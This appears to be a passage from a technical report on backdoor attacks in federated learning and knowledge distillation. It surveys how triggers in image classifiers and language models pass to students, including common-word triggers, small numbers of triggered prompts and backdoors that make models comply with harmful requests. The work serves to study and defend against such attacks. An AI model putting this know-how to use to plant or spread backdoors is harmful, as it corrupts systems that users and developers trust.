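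If any member gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, the logarithmic pool also gives it zero, whatever probabilities the other members give. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect. The backdoored client in the example determines the pooled prediction in much the same way. At $L=45$ its model gives "cat" a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-20}$, which is nearly a veto. The honest models still give "truck" 0.7 per cent, so they lower the pooled probability of "truck" much less than the backdoored model lowers that of "cat".

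Developers have good reasons to average logits when they trust every model. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compared the two rules for ensembles of two to eight different networks and found that averaging logits was more accurate at every size. *E-SMAD* (2026) recommends averaging logits as a defence against inputs that an attacker has slightly altered, but there the attacker controls none of the models. In federated learning, the attacker may own one of the teachers.

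A server can easily switch from averaging logits to averaging probabilities by applying softmax to each client's logits first. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) combines teachers this way, though not for security. The switch might reduce accuracy somewhat, and a backdoored client could still add up to its full share of the average to the target's probability. In FedDF, the server could also compare the size of the clients' logits, because it runs every model itself. This would reveal an extreme $L$ only if the backdoored model also produced unusually large logits on the server's inputs, which normally contain no trigger.

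### Voting ensembles with a guarantee

Voting removes the influence of confidence. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, used it to build a system with a mathematical guarantee of security. The server trains several hundred global models instead of one, each with a different random group of $k$ clients, and classifies every input by majority vote.

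Suppose $m$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. The share of possible groups with at least one malicious member is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

In the worst case, all the models from these groups switch their votes from the leading label $y$ to the runner-up $z$. That reduces the lead by twice their share, so $y$ still wins if

$$p_y - p_z \;>\; 2 - 2\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

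where $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the shares of the vote that the two labels would get without malicious clients. With 1,000 clients, groups of ten and 20 malicious clients, about 18 per cent of the groups have a malicious member. A label is safe if it leads by more than 37 percentage points.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the system classified 88 per cent of the test images correctly with a guarantee against 20 malicious clients out of 1,000. With 61 malicious clients, the guarantee no longer covered any image. A single FedAvg model has no such guarantee even against one malicious client. When all clients are honest, the system is somewhat less accurate than a single FedAvg model, because each of its models learns from only ten clients.

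*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method with groups that do not overlap, so each malicious client can affect only one vote. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, 100 malicious clients can change at most 100 votes, so a label that leads by more than 200 votes is safe. In this setting, the method guaranteed correct answers on 81 per cent of the MNIST test images.

These guarantees hold for any attack, including a backdoor, because a picture with a grey square is an input like any other. If models trained without malicious clients would classify it as a cat by a wide enough margin, the ensemble will also classify it as a cat. However, the server has to keep hundreds of models and run them all for every prediction, which distillation avoids.

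The guarantee covers the ensemble's vote on a triggered picture and does not automatically extend to a student distilled from the ensemble. The student is trained on the ensemble's predictions for the distillation data, but it later classifies triggered pictures without the ensemble.

The student would be safe in the special case where the guarantee covers the vote on every distillation input, the student trains only on the winning labels, and nothing else in its training depends on the clients. Malicious clients then cannot change anything the student learns from, so it turns out the same as it would have without them.

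Few systems are likely to meet these conditions. Even on MNIST, up to 12 per cent of the votes may have lacked a guarantee against 20 malicious clients. The server could discard the inputs that lack a guarantee, but malicious clients may be able to influence which inputs those are. Close votes are especially vulnerable. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), which trains a student on the votes of many teachers to protect privacy, points out that a single teacher can decide a near tie. With soft labels, malicious clients can affect the student even without changing the winner, because the student also learns from the shares of the vote. A student that starts from the clients' averaged parameters, as in FedDF, fails the last condition.

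### Accuracy and attack success

Roux and colleagues, both of Tang's teams, and Yu and colleagues all judged an attack by how much it lowered accuracy. None measured the attack success rate, so their experiments would not have revealed a backdoor.

The bound on the gradient is similarly limited because it covers only training on the public inputs. On ordinary pictures, a backdoored client gives nearly the same probabilities as the honest clients, so $\bar Y_B$ is close to $\bar Y_H$. If one client in ten is backdoored and its predictions are 0.02 away from the honest mean, the error in the gradient is at most $0.002\,C$, compared with $0.14\,C$ if its predictions were as far from the honest mean as possible.

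A client that hardly changes the soft labels should hardly change the student's answers on ordinary pictures, but this reasoning doesn't extend to triggered pictures. If the distillation data contain no grey squares, the student never trains on the honest teachers' correct answers for pictures with one, so those teachers do nothing to correct even a weak tendency to answer "truck". However, a backdoored model's predictions on ordinary pictures may contain too little information about the square to create such a tendency.

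If triggered pictures do occur in the distillation data, averaging probabilities gives some protection. In the example with ten clients, the student would learn to give "truck" a probability of about 0.11 and would still predict "cat". But this is the result of a single round, and in the next round the honest clients start from a global model that is already slightly biased towards the target.

A rough model shows how this could add up. Assume that the student matches its soft labels exactly, and that a fraction $r$ of the target's probability survives the honest clients' local training. If one client in ten is backdoored, the probability of "truck" on triggered pictures after round $t$ is about

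$$p_t = 0.1 + 0.9\,r\,p_{t-1}, \qquad p_0 = 0 .$$

If half the probability survives from one round to the next, $p_t$ levels off at 0.18 and the backdoor never takes over. If 90 per cent survives, $p_t$ passes one half in the fifteenth round. Real training will not follow this formula closely, but limiting what one client can do in each round is not enough to rule out a backdoor, because the outcome also depends on how much of the backdoor the honest clients remove between rounds.

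## When a student learns a backdoor from its teacher

A test with one teacher and one student is the simplest way to find out whether a backdoor can pass through predictions. It is also the most favourable case for the attacker, because a lone teacher determines every soft label, whereas a federated server averages a backdoored client's predictions with those of honest clients. The student starts from parameters that the attacker has not touched, so it cannot inherit the backdoor through them. Researchers have found almost no transfer in some of these tests and nearly complete transfer in others. The difference depends mostly on the inputs the student trains on and, for language models, on how much of the teacher's output it learns from.

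### Real images and substitutes

In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained ten teachers on CIFAR-10, each with a different backdoor. The triggers ranged from small patterns in a corner to faint changes across the whole picture. Every teacher classified at least 94 per cent of triggered pictures as the target class and 90 to 94 per cent of clean ones correctly. A smaller network then learned from each teacher's soft labels.

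When the distillation data were 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the backdoors largely disappeared. The students' attack success rates ranged from 0 to 18 per cent, and eight of the ten were below 10 per cent. Some of the remaining successes may have been ordinary mistakes, since these students misclassified more than a fifth of clean images.

Hong and colleagues also tried three methods that need none of the teacher's training data:

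- ZSKT trains a generator to produce images on which the teacher and the student disagree.
- CMI also produces synthetic images, but with extra training objectives that improve their quality.
- The third method cuts 10,000 patches out of a single large photograph and uses those.

Each method transferred three to eight of the ten backdoors with an attack success rate above 90 per cent. A watermark trigger reached 94 per cent with ZSKT, 99 per cent with CMI and 100 per cent with the photograph patches, but 11 per cent with clean CIFAR-10 images.

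It is hard to predict which backdoors will transfer. With ZSKT, a grid pattern in the corner reached an attack success rate of 97 per cent, but a small square in the corner reached only 38 per cent. Hong and colleagues note that several triggers spread over the whole picture failed, but the watermark, which is also spread out, transferred in all three cases. The teacher's architecture matters too. When they replaced the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one, the grid pattern's success rate after ZSKT fell from 97 to 5 per cent. On a set of German traffic signs, however, every backdoor they tested transferred through ZSKT.

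Using clean images from the right domain doesn't guarantee that the student will avoid the backdoor either. *BackWeak* (2025) reports image backdoors that reliably transfer to students with various architectures through standard distillation. Hong and colleagues' result therefore applies to the ten backdoors they tested, none of which had been designed to survive distillation on clean data.

### How substitute images can transfer a backdoor

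Hong and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the synthetic images drift towards the trigger. As before, let $p$ stand for the teacher's soft labels and $q$ for the student's, and let $x'$ be a picture $x$ with the trigger added. ZSKT trains its generator to make $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ as large as possible. A student without the backdoor ignores the trigger, so $q(x') = q(x)$ and

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x') \,\|\, q(x')\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x') \,\|\, q(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, q(x)\big).$$

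The inequality holds when the two models roughly agree on the ordinary picture. Suppose both give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest equally among the other nine classes, so their divergence is zero. If adding a grey square makes the teacher give "truck" a probability of 0.99 but doesn't change the student's prediction, the divergence rises to about 4.4. Training therefore rewards the generator for producing any pattern that has the same effect as the square.

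This argument shows only that the generator could find the trigger. The synthetic images contain no trigger that a person can see. However, a defence that steers the generator away from suspicious images almost eliminated the grid backdoor, which is some indirect evidence that the generator does find the trigger. DENSE has a similar term in its generator's loss, but there the backdoored model is only one of several whose outputs the server averages.

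The other explanation is that the soft labels themselves carry the backdoor. The photograph patches contain no trigger and the teacher plays no part in choosing them, but distilling on them also transferred backdoors, so the teacher's soft labels for trigger-free inputs must have been enough. Hong and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs, about which the teacher is unsure, partly activate the same neurons as the trigger. The soft labels would then give more probability to the backdoor's target class, and the student would learn to associate the features those neurons detect with that class.

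To test this, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's logits for triggered pictures from its logits for clean ones, then applied it to the logits for the distillation images. The classifier flagged three to four times as many photograph patches for the watermark, which had transferred, as for an invisible trigger that had not. This fits the explanation, but it compares only two triggers. The same test on synthetic images showed no clear pattern.

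In FedDF, the choice of distillation data may therefore affect security as well as accuracy. Pictures that resemble the clients' data appear to be safest, though a server often cannot obtain them. Averaging over several teachers might weaken the effect, but Hong and colleagues leave that question open.

### Rare and common trigger words

Researchers can study the trigger's role more closely in language models, because they can count how often its words occur in the distillation data. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a student can learn to match these probabilities as an image classifier matches soft labels.

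In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six backdoors from earlier work, each of which makes the open model Llama 2 comply with harmful requests that contain a certain word or phrase. They distilled each backdoored model into a clean copy of Llama 2 using Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. None of the students complied with more than 6 per cent of the triggered requests.

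Five of the six teachers were a weak test because they complied with only 10 to 37 per cent of triggered requests. The sixth was a more informative test because it complied with 93 per cent, and its student complied with 2 per cent.

De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the rarity of the triggers. Attackers usually choose uncommon words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and these words occurred in about 1 per cent or fewer of Alpaca's instructions. The teacher's probabilities on the remaining instructions gave the student little or no information about the triggers.

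They then made triggers out of three words that are each common in the distillation data but seldom occur together. The teacher, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, complied with 99 per cent of requests that contained the trigger. After distillation on Alpaca, a student with 3 billion parameters complied with 24 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and 2 per cent without it. In a harmless version, where the trigger makes the model reply in French, the student replied in French to 63 per cent of inputs with the trigger and 2 per cent without it. When the attacker chose trigger words from three datasets instead of one, a student distilled on real chatbot conversations complied with about 60 per cent of harmful requests that contained a trigger.

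They argue that each word alone slightly raises the teacher's probabilities for the target behaviour, too little to change its answer but enough for the student to learn from. To check this, they removed every instruction that contained any of the three words, then gradually put those instructions back. The more of them the data contained, the more of the backdoor the student acquired. All three words occurred together in 128 of the instructions, so the data did contain the full trigger, but most of the effect came from the far more numerous instructions with exactly one of the words.

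Some of the lower success rates are hard to interpret because distillation alone can weaken a model's safety training. Students of a clean teacher complied with about 10 per cent of harmful requests, and with 20 per cent after distillation on mathematics problems. When the attacker had chosen the trigger for Alpaca but the backdoored teacher's students learned from chatbot conversations or programming tasks, they complied with 8 or 9 per cent of harmful requests containing the trigger. That is no more than the clean teacher's students, but without the trigger the backdoored teacher's students complied with only about 2 per cent.

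A high attack success rate can be misleading in the same way. In one pair of Alibaba's open Qwen models, the student complied with 63 per cent of triggered requests but also with 45 per cent of untriggered ones. When De Muri and colleagues distilled Llama 2 into a Mistral model, the student complied with 21 per cent of requests whether or not they contained the trigger. The attack success rate must therefore be reported with the false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the target behaviour.

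For images, the nearest equivalent of a common word is a feature that ordinary pictures already contain. The racing stripes that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used as an example are more like common words, since a public collection of car photographs will probably include a few cars with them. A grey square in the corner is like a rare word.

### A small number of triggered prompts

The distillation data may also contain the full trigger. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much exposure to the trigger a student needs to learn the backdoor. They used four pairs of Llama and Qwen models. Each teacher showed the target behaviour on at least 85 per cent of triggered inputs and at most 10 per cent of clean ones. The attacker supplied the teacher and a small number of triggered prompts without answers.

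In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to each prompt, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training lowers

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the student's answer and $y_{<k}$ the part of it before token $k$. The order of $p$ and $q$ in the divergence is reversed. This version penalises the student for rating a token highly when the teacher considers it unlikely.

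Each student trained on roughly 10,000 prompts. When about 50 of them (0.5 per cent) contained the trigger, the attack success rate for harmful requests was between 31.7 and 71.7 per cent, depending on the pair of models. When about 200 (2 per cent) did, the rate exceeded 60 per cent in several pairs and reached 89.2 per cent in one. Backdoors with other targets also transferred. At 2 per cent, one that flipped the label in a sentiment task succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in all four pairs.

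One possible explanation is that the student sometimes writes a harmful answer by chance, which the teacher then reinforces. Fu and colleagues tested this by discarding all the student's harmful answers before the teacher rated them. The backdoor still transferred, and it still grew stronger with exposure.

The loss function shows how this can happen. Suppose the student begins its answer with a word of refusal with probability 0.9, and count all other words as a single alternative. If the teacher also gives that word 0.9, the divergence is zero. If the trigger lowers the teacher's probability to 0.1, the divergence rises to about 1.8. Training then makes the student less likely to refuse after the trigger, even though it has never written a harmful answer.

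Fu and colleagues also altered the teacher's probabilities directly. For each prompt they had a triggered and a clean version, for which the teacher gave log-probabilities $\ell_T$ and $\ell_C$. They replaced both with the softmax of the average,

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\ell_T+\ell_C}{2}\right),$$

which removes the difference between the two versions and keeps what they have in common. Student behaviour on triggered and clean inputs then became nearly the same. In another test they kept the size of the difference but swapped its direction in half of the pairs. This also weakened the backdoor, and in some pairs of models it reversed the effect. The student evidently needs a consistent difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger.

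If this carries over to federated systems, a server's operator should care a great deal about who can add to its distillation data. An attacker who controls one client and can add 50 unlabelled, triggered inputs to a public dataset of 10,000 would create the same exposure. But the attacker's teacher would be only one of many, and the honest teachers would give correct soft labels for those inputs.

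### Text or probabilities

Developers often distil a language model through sequence distillation, which trains the student on text written by the teacher without using the teacher's probabilities. Fu and colleagues compared this method with three others at 2 per cent exposure, using Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters as both teacher and student. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the student complied with, and the standard deviation.

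| Method | Who writes the answers | What the student learns to match | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities, reversed divergence | 89.2 ± 8.8 | 15.8 ± 13.8 |
| Standard logit distillation | Teacher | Probabilities, usual divergence | 61.7 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 2.9 |
| Sequence distillation | Teacher | Text | 56.7 ± 10.4 | 6.7 ± 2.9 |
| Logit distillation, reversed divergence | Teacher | Probabilities, reversed divergence | 53.3 ± 2.9 | 16.7 ± 12.6 |

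Logit distillation barely outperformed sequence distillation, and the five-point gap is smaller than the spread. Reversing the divergence did not help while the teacher wrote the answers, and the large increase came only when the student wrote them. An image classifier gives one answer per picture and writes no text that could affect its later training, so this advantage has no direct counterpart in FedDF. It would matter in a federated system that distils language models on-policy.

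The comparison is quite different when the data contain no triggered prompts. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma teachers a backdoor that makes them refuse ordinary requests containing a trigger, which was either a rare made-up word or a combination of common words. (Gemma is Google's family of open models.) They used 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, for distillation. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests that the students refused.

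| Student | Rare word, teacher's text | Rare word, probabilities | Common words, teacher's text | Common words, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 2.5 | 41.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 1.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Sequence distillation transferred essentially none of the backdoor. Across four triggers and two kinds of distillation data, the students that learned from text refused an average of 1.7 per cent of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.2 per cent for models without distillation. Logit distillation transferred a good deal of the backdoor, especially when the trigger was made of common words.

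The two studies are compatible. A student can learn the backdoor from the teacher's text when triggered prompts are present, because the teacher's answers to them display the target behaviour. Without those prompts, the answers are normal and only the probabilities contain traces of the backdoor. A federated server that distils soft labels is using the more dangerous form of output. Hard labels might be safer, with some loss of accuracy, but this needs to be tested on image classifiers.

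Mansurov and colleagues ran most settings only once, so small differences between results mean little. The larger student in each family also started from the same model as its teacher, which may have made transfer easier.

Their rare-word results partly conflict with those of De Muri and colleagues, whose students also matched probabilities but acquired almost no rare-word backdoors. This may be because most of De Muri and colleagues' teachers had much weaker backdoors, whereas these teachers refused at least 98 per cent of triggered requests. The behaviour the backdoor triggers may also matter. Safety-trained models have already been trained to refuse, so a weak training signal could be enough to make them refuse triggered requests, while complying with harmful requests goes against their earlier training.

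### Inherited or learned from the data

A student that trains on triggered examples might learn the backdoor from those examples rather than the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, separated the two possibilities using models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The trigger was a rare two-letter string, and the target response was a fixed refusal sentence. Of the 3,000 prompts used for distillation, 150 contained the trigger, either at the end of the instruction or at a random place within it.

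For comparison, Sumit and colleagues trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts paired with human-written answers if clean and the refusal if triggered. They scored every model by its selectivity, the rate at which it refused on the exact trigger minus its average refusal rate on six other two-letter strings. A model that refuses on any odd string has a selectivity near zero, even if its attack success rate is high.

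| Family and position of the trigger | Student with a backdoored teacher | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, at the end | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, random | −0.03 | −0.01 |

When the trigger was at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned nearly the same backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone as they did with a teacher, and they refused 87 to 93 per cent of triggered inputs. The Qwen student, the smallest at half a billion parameters, learned it only with the teacher. When the trigger could be anywhere, the teacher made a clear difference for the Llama and Gemma students, but the Qwen student did not learn a selective backdoor with or without the teacher.

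Much of the teacher's effect on Qwen came from the text of its answers. Students trained on that text without the teacher's probabilities refused on 62 per cent of inputs with the trigger at the end, compared with about 10 per cent without a teacher and 95 per cent with full distillation. Using the teacher's text raised the rate from 10 to 62 per cent even though it changed only the 2,850 clean answers and left the triggered examples the same. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student finds a related model's answers easier to fit than human writing, which may leave more of its capacity for the few poisoned examples, but they did not test this.

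The student's backdoor can also differ from the teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of an instruction refused 44 to 89 per cent of inputs when the trigger was in the middle. Their students refused only 10 to 14 per cent of such inputs, but 85 to 88 per cent when the trigger was at the end, as it was in the distillation data. An auditor who tested only the middle position would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

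In a test with Qwen, 60 triggered prompts had almost no effect, 150 were enough to transfer the backdoor, and using 300 made little further difference. Without any triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every model family. That last result may understate the transfer, because Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that begin with the exact refusal sentence. Mansurov and colleagues found that exact matching gave a score of 0 per cent for all their distilled students, including the one that refused 85.5 per cent of triggered requests in its own words.

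FedDF distills on unlabelled data, so a student cannot learn a backdoor from poisoned labels at this stage. In FedMD it could, because the public data are labelled. A useful control for experiments on either system is to repeat the distillation on the same data with only honest teachers. If the resulting student has a backdoor, it did not come from a malicious client's predictions.

### Clean teachers and dormant backdoors

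A clean teacher normally protects a student from poisoned labels. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) added images with a trigger and a false label to the data used to distill a clean CIFAR-10 teacher. When the student learned only from the data's labels, the attack success rate was close to 100 per cent. The rate fell steadily as they gave the teacher's soft labels more weight, and was close to zero when the student learned only from the soft labels, because the teacher still classified the triggered images correctly.

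The protection failed when the clean teacher itself misclassified the poisoned pictures as the target, because its soft labels then supported the backdoor. For the most effective types of picture, the student gave the target on 99 to 100 per cent of triggered test images, even when it learned from soft labels alone. Its accuracy on clean images was no lower than that of a student trained on clean data. Other types worked much less well, with success rates as low as 6 per cent. Ma and colleagues found similar results with ImageNet photographs and other architectures, and making the student smaller did not remove the backdoor.

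In these tests the attacker poisoned every picture of one class, deer, so that deer with the trigger would be classified as frogs. When the attacker replaced only a tenth of the deer pictures, the attack success rate was still about 75 per cent. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a tenth is 500 pictures, or 1 per cent of the whole training set.

This kind of attack on a federated system would not require a malicious client. Inspecting updates could not reveal it, because no client would have tampered with its model. The attack would be harder against an ensemble, because most of the models may correctly classify a picture that one of them misclassifies. But client models that all start from the same global model could make many of the same mistakes.

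Checking the teacher for a backdoor can also miss one. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a backdoor can lie dormant in a teacher that behaves normally even on triggered inputs, and become active only in a student distilled on clean data.

### Conditions and outcomes

The table lists the main results for one teacher and one student. Attack success rates for different targets are not directly comparable.

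| Condition | Study | Student's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, clean images from the teacher's domain | Hong and colleagues | 0–18% for ten backdoors |
| Image classifier, synthetic images or patches of one photograph | Hong and colleagues | Above 90% for three to eight of the ten, depending on the method |
| Language model, probabilities, rare triggers | De Muri and colleagues | Below 6% |
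| Language model, probabilities, trigger made of common words | De Muri and colleagues | For harmful requests, 24% after distillation on Alpaca and about 60% on chatbot conversations |
| Language model, teacher's text, no triggered prompts | Mansurov and colleagues | 0–5.5% |
| Language model, probabilities on ordinary questions, no triggered prompts | Mansurov and colleagues | 6.5–85.5% |
| Language model, on-policy, 0.5% triggered prompts | Fu and colleagues | 31.7–71.7% |
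| Language model, on-policy, 2% triggered prompts | Fu and colleagues | Up to 89.2% for harmful requests |
| Language model, teacher's text, 2% triggered prompts | Fu and colleagues | 56.7% |
| Language model, no teacher, 5% poisoned examples with the trigger at the end | Sumit and colleagues | 87–93% in Llama and Gemma, about 10% in Qwen |
| Image classifier, clean teacher, a tenth of one class poisoned | Ma and colleagues | About 75% |

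## Teachers and students that start from the same weights

In a FedDF system where every model has the same architecture, the clients and the student start each round at or near the broadcast parameters $w_t$. In Hong and colleagues' image tests, the student was instead a smaller network that shared no parameters with its teacher.

A backdoor may pass more easily from teacher to student through predictions if both start from the same weights. When two networks start with the same parameters, a small change in one network's outputs partly indicates which of its parameters changed. The other network can copy that change by learning to match the outputs, and its behavior may then also change on inputs outside the distillation data.

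### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not, for example, from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student.

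In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a preference for cats. Their student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1 per cent of answers, compared with 2.9 per cent for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

A backdoor is harder to transfer than a preference because the student has to learn both the behaviour and the trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The teachers then wrote number sequences that contained no names or French. Students from the same base model learned to match the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 of these sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with a female name, compared with 95.5 per cent for the teachers, and on none of the other prompts. They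 also answered in French on 20.2 per cent of prompts with female names that the teachers had not been trained on.

The transfer was fragile. The three students' rates ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent, and the results depended strongly on which layers the researchers trained. A student that learned only from the teacher's text needed 50 times as many sequences, and its rate peaked at 17.0 per cent, then fell to 8.5 per cent.

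A shared base model does not guarantee that a backdoor passes to the student either. De Muri and colleagues' strongest rare-word backdoor almost disappeared during distillation, even though the teacher and student both came from Llama 2.

### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same parameters $w$. The teacher takes one small step $\Delta = -\eta\,\nabla L(w)$ to lower some loss $L$. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output on those inputs changes when each parameter changes slightly. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the student's step $\delta$ as

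$$\delta \;\propto\; J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta \;\propto\; \|J\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The student's step therefore points partly in the same direction as the teacher's, unless the teacher's step left its outputs on those inputs unchanged to a first approximation. Even then, the student's step does not point away from the teacher's. Because the teacher's step lowered $L$, the student's step lowers it too, even if the student is never trained on the data that define $L$.

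The theorem requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights and the steps to be small. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) points out that it covers only the first step and doesn't guarantee that later steps will also move the student toward the teacher.

The theorem also guarantees only that a backdoored client's combined loss on clean and triggered inputs falls. The whole improvement could come from the clean inputs, so the loss on triggered inputs may not fall.

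### An image classifier that learns digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues' second demonstration used a small digit classifier with ten ordinary logits and three extra ones that stand for no class. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten ordinary logits. The student started from the same random parameters as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra logits on images of random noise, so its training included no digit images and none of the teacher's digit scores.

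Kitkana and Arora ran this experiment 100 times. The students classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly on average, with individual results between 26 and 76 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent by chance. The student moved in a direction almost perpendicular to the one that would have improved digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive in 78 per cent of steps. These small overlaps evidently added up, because accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent when Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap from each step, although the student matched the extra logits just as well.

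In Li and colleagues' version, the student reached 75.2 per cent when it started from the same weights as the teacher and 9.5 per cent when it started from different ones. Noise also worked better than real pictures of digits. Li and colleagues suggest that noise activates a wider range of the network's features and so exposes more of what the teacher learned.

Zhang and Chen, who mainly study quantum networks, ran a test closer to a backdoor. They trained conventional networks on digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same clean network as the teacher and matched only the teacher's digit logits on pictures of digits. A network with just four hidden units picked up roughly 41 per cent of the teacher's confusion, though this figure is uncertain. Wider networks picked up less, and convolutional networks, a standard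 type for images, picked up almost none. A FedDF student might learn more, because it matches the logits of every class, including the backdoor's target.

### Disputes over language models

Researchers usually fine-tune large language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the original parameters and trains two small matrices, whose product is added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions the change can take.

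In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect in language models depends on LoRA. In their tests it was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's text. A ChatGPT prompt used in training became, in effect, a trigger for one student's preference for wolves. The student named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of answers when it received that prompt again, but in only 0.9 per cent with Qwen's default prompt.

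Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three language models. Where transfer did occur, they attribute most of it to a single steering vector, a fixed direction that the student learns to add to its internal signals. In their experiments, transfer also required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the steps for each parameter separately; it did not occur with plain gradient descent.

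Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute both limits in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They transferred preferences in Pythia-160M, a small language model, by training all its parameters with plain gradient descent. They also found some transfer between models with different starting parameters. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the median gain in those cases.

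| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes a large difference. The models in the second row had gone through an entire pretraining run since their shared start, whereas clients in a federation have trained separately for only one round.

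The dispute over LoRA matters mainly for federations that train language models. Blank et al. note that the digit classifier in Cloud et al. learned with various optimisers, and even from a single step of plain gradient descent. Zhang and Chen's results with convolutional networks are the more serious reason for doubt about image classifiers.

Tests for only the teacher's exact trait may also understate the transfer. In Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), another trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75 per cent of cases. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". If image backdoors behave similarly, a student might classify pictures containing the trigger as cars when the attacker's target was "truck".

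### What a linear approximation implies

The derivation below is this report's own, but much of it parallels published work. *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the Kullback–Leibler loss, and Zhang and Chen give the formula for a single teacher.

Let $\Delta_k$ be client $k$'s update and $\bar\Delta$ the plain average of the $m$ updates. If the updates are small, each client's logits change roughly in proportion to them:

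$$z(x;\, w_t+\Delta_k) \;\approx\; z(x;\, w_t) + J(x)\,\Delta_k .$$

Here $J(x)$ contains the rows of $J$ that belong to input $x$. Averaging the logits over all clients gives

$$\bar z(x) \;\approx\; z(x;\, w_t) + J(x)\,\bar\Delta ,$$

which is what a single model with averaged parameters would output. Now suppose the student also starts from $w_t$, moves by $\delta$, and tries to match these logits with the smallest squared error:

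$$\sum_x \big\|J(x)\,(\delta-\bar\Delta)\big\|^2 .$$

The error is zero if $\delta=\bar\Delta$. It is also zero if the two differ only along directions that leave every logit on the distillation data unchanged. The distillation data cannot detect those directions, so plain gradient descent never moves the student along them. It ends at

$$\delta^\star = P\,\bar\Delta ,$$

where $P$ is the projection that removes the undetected directions and keeps the rest. Distillation from a shared start therefore resembles parameter averaging with part of the average update missing.

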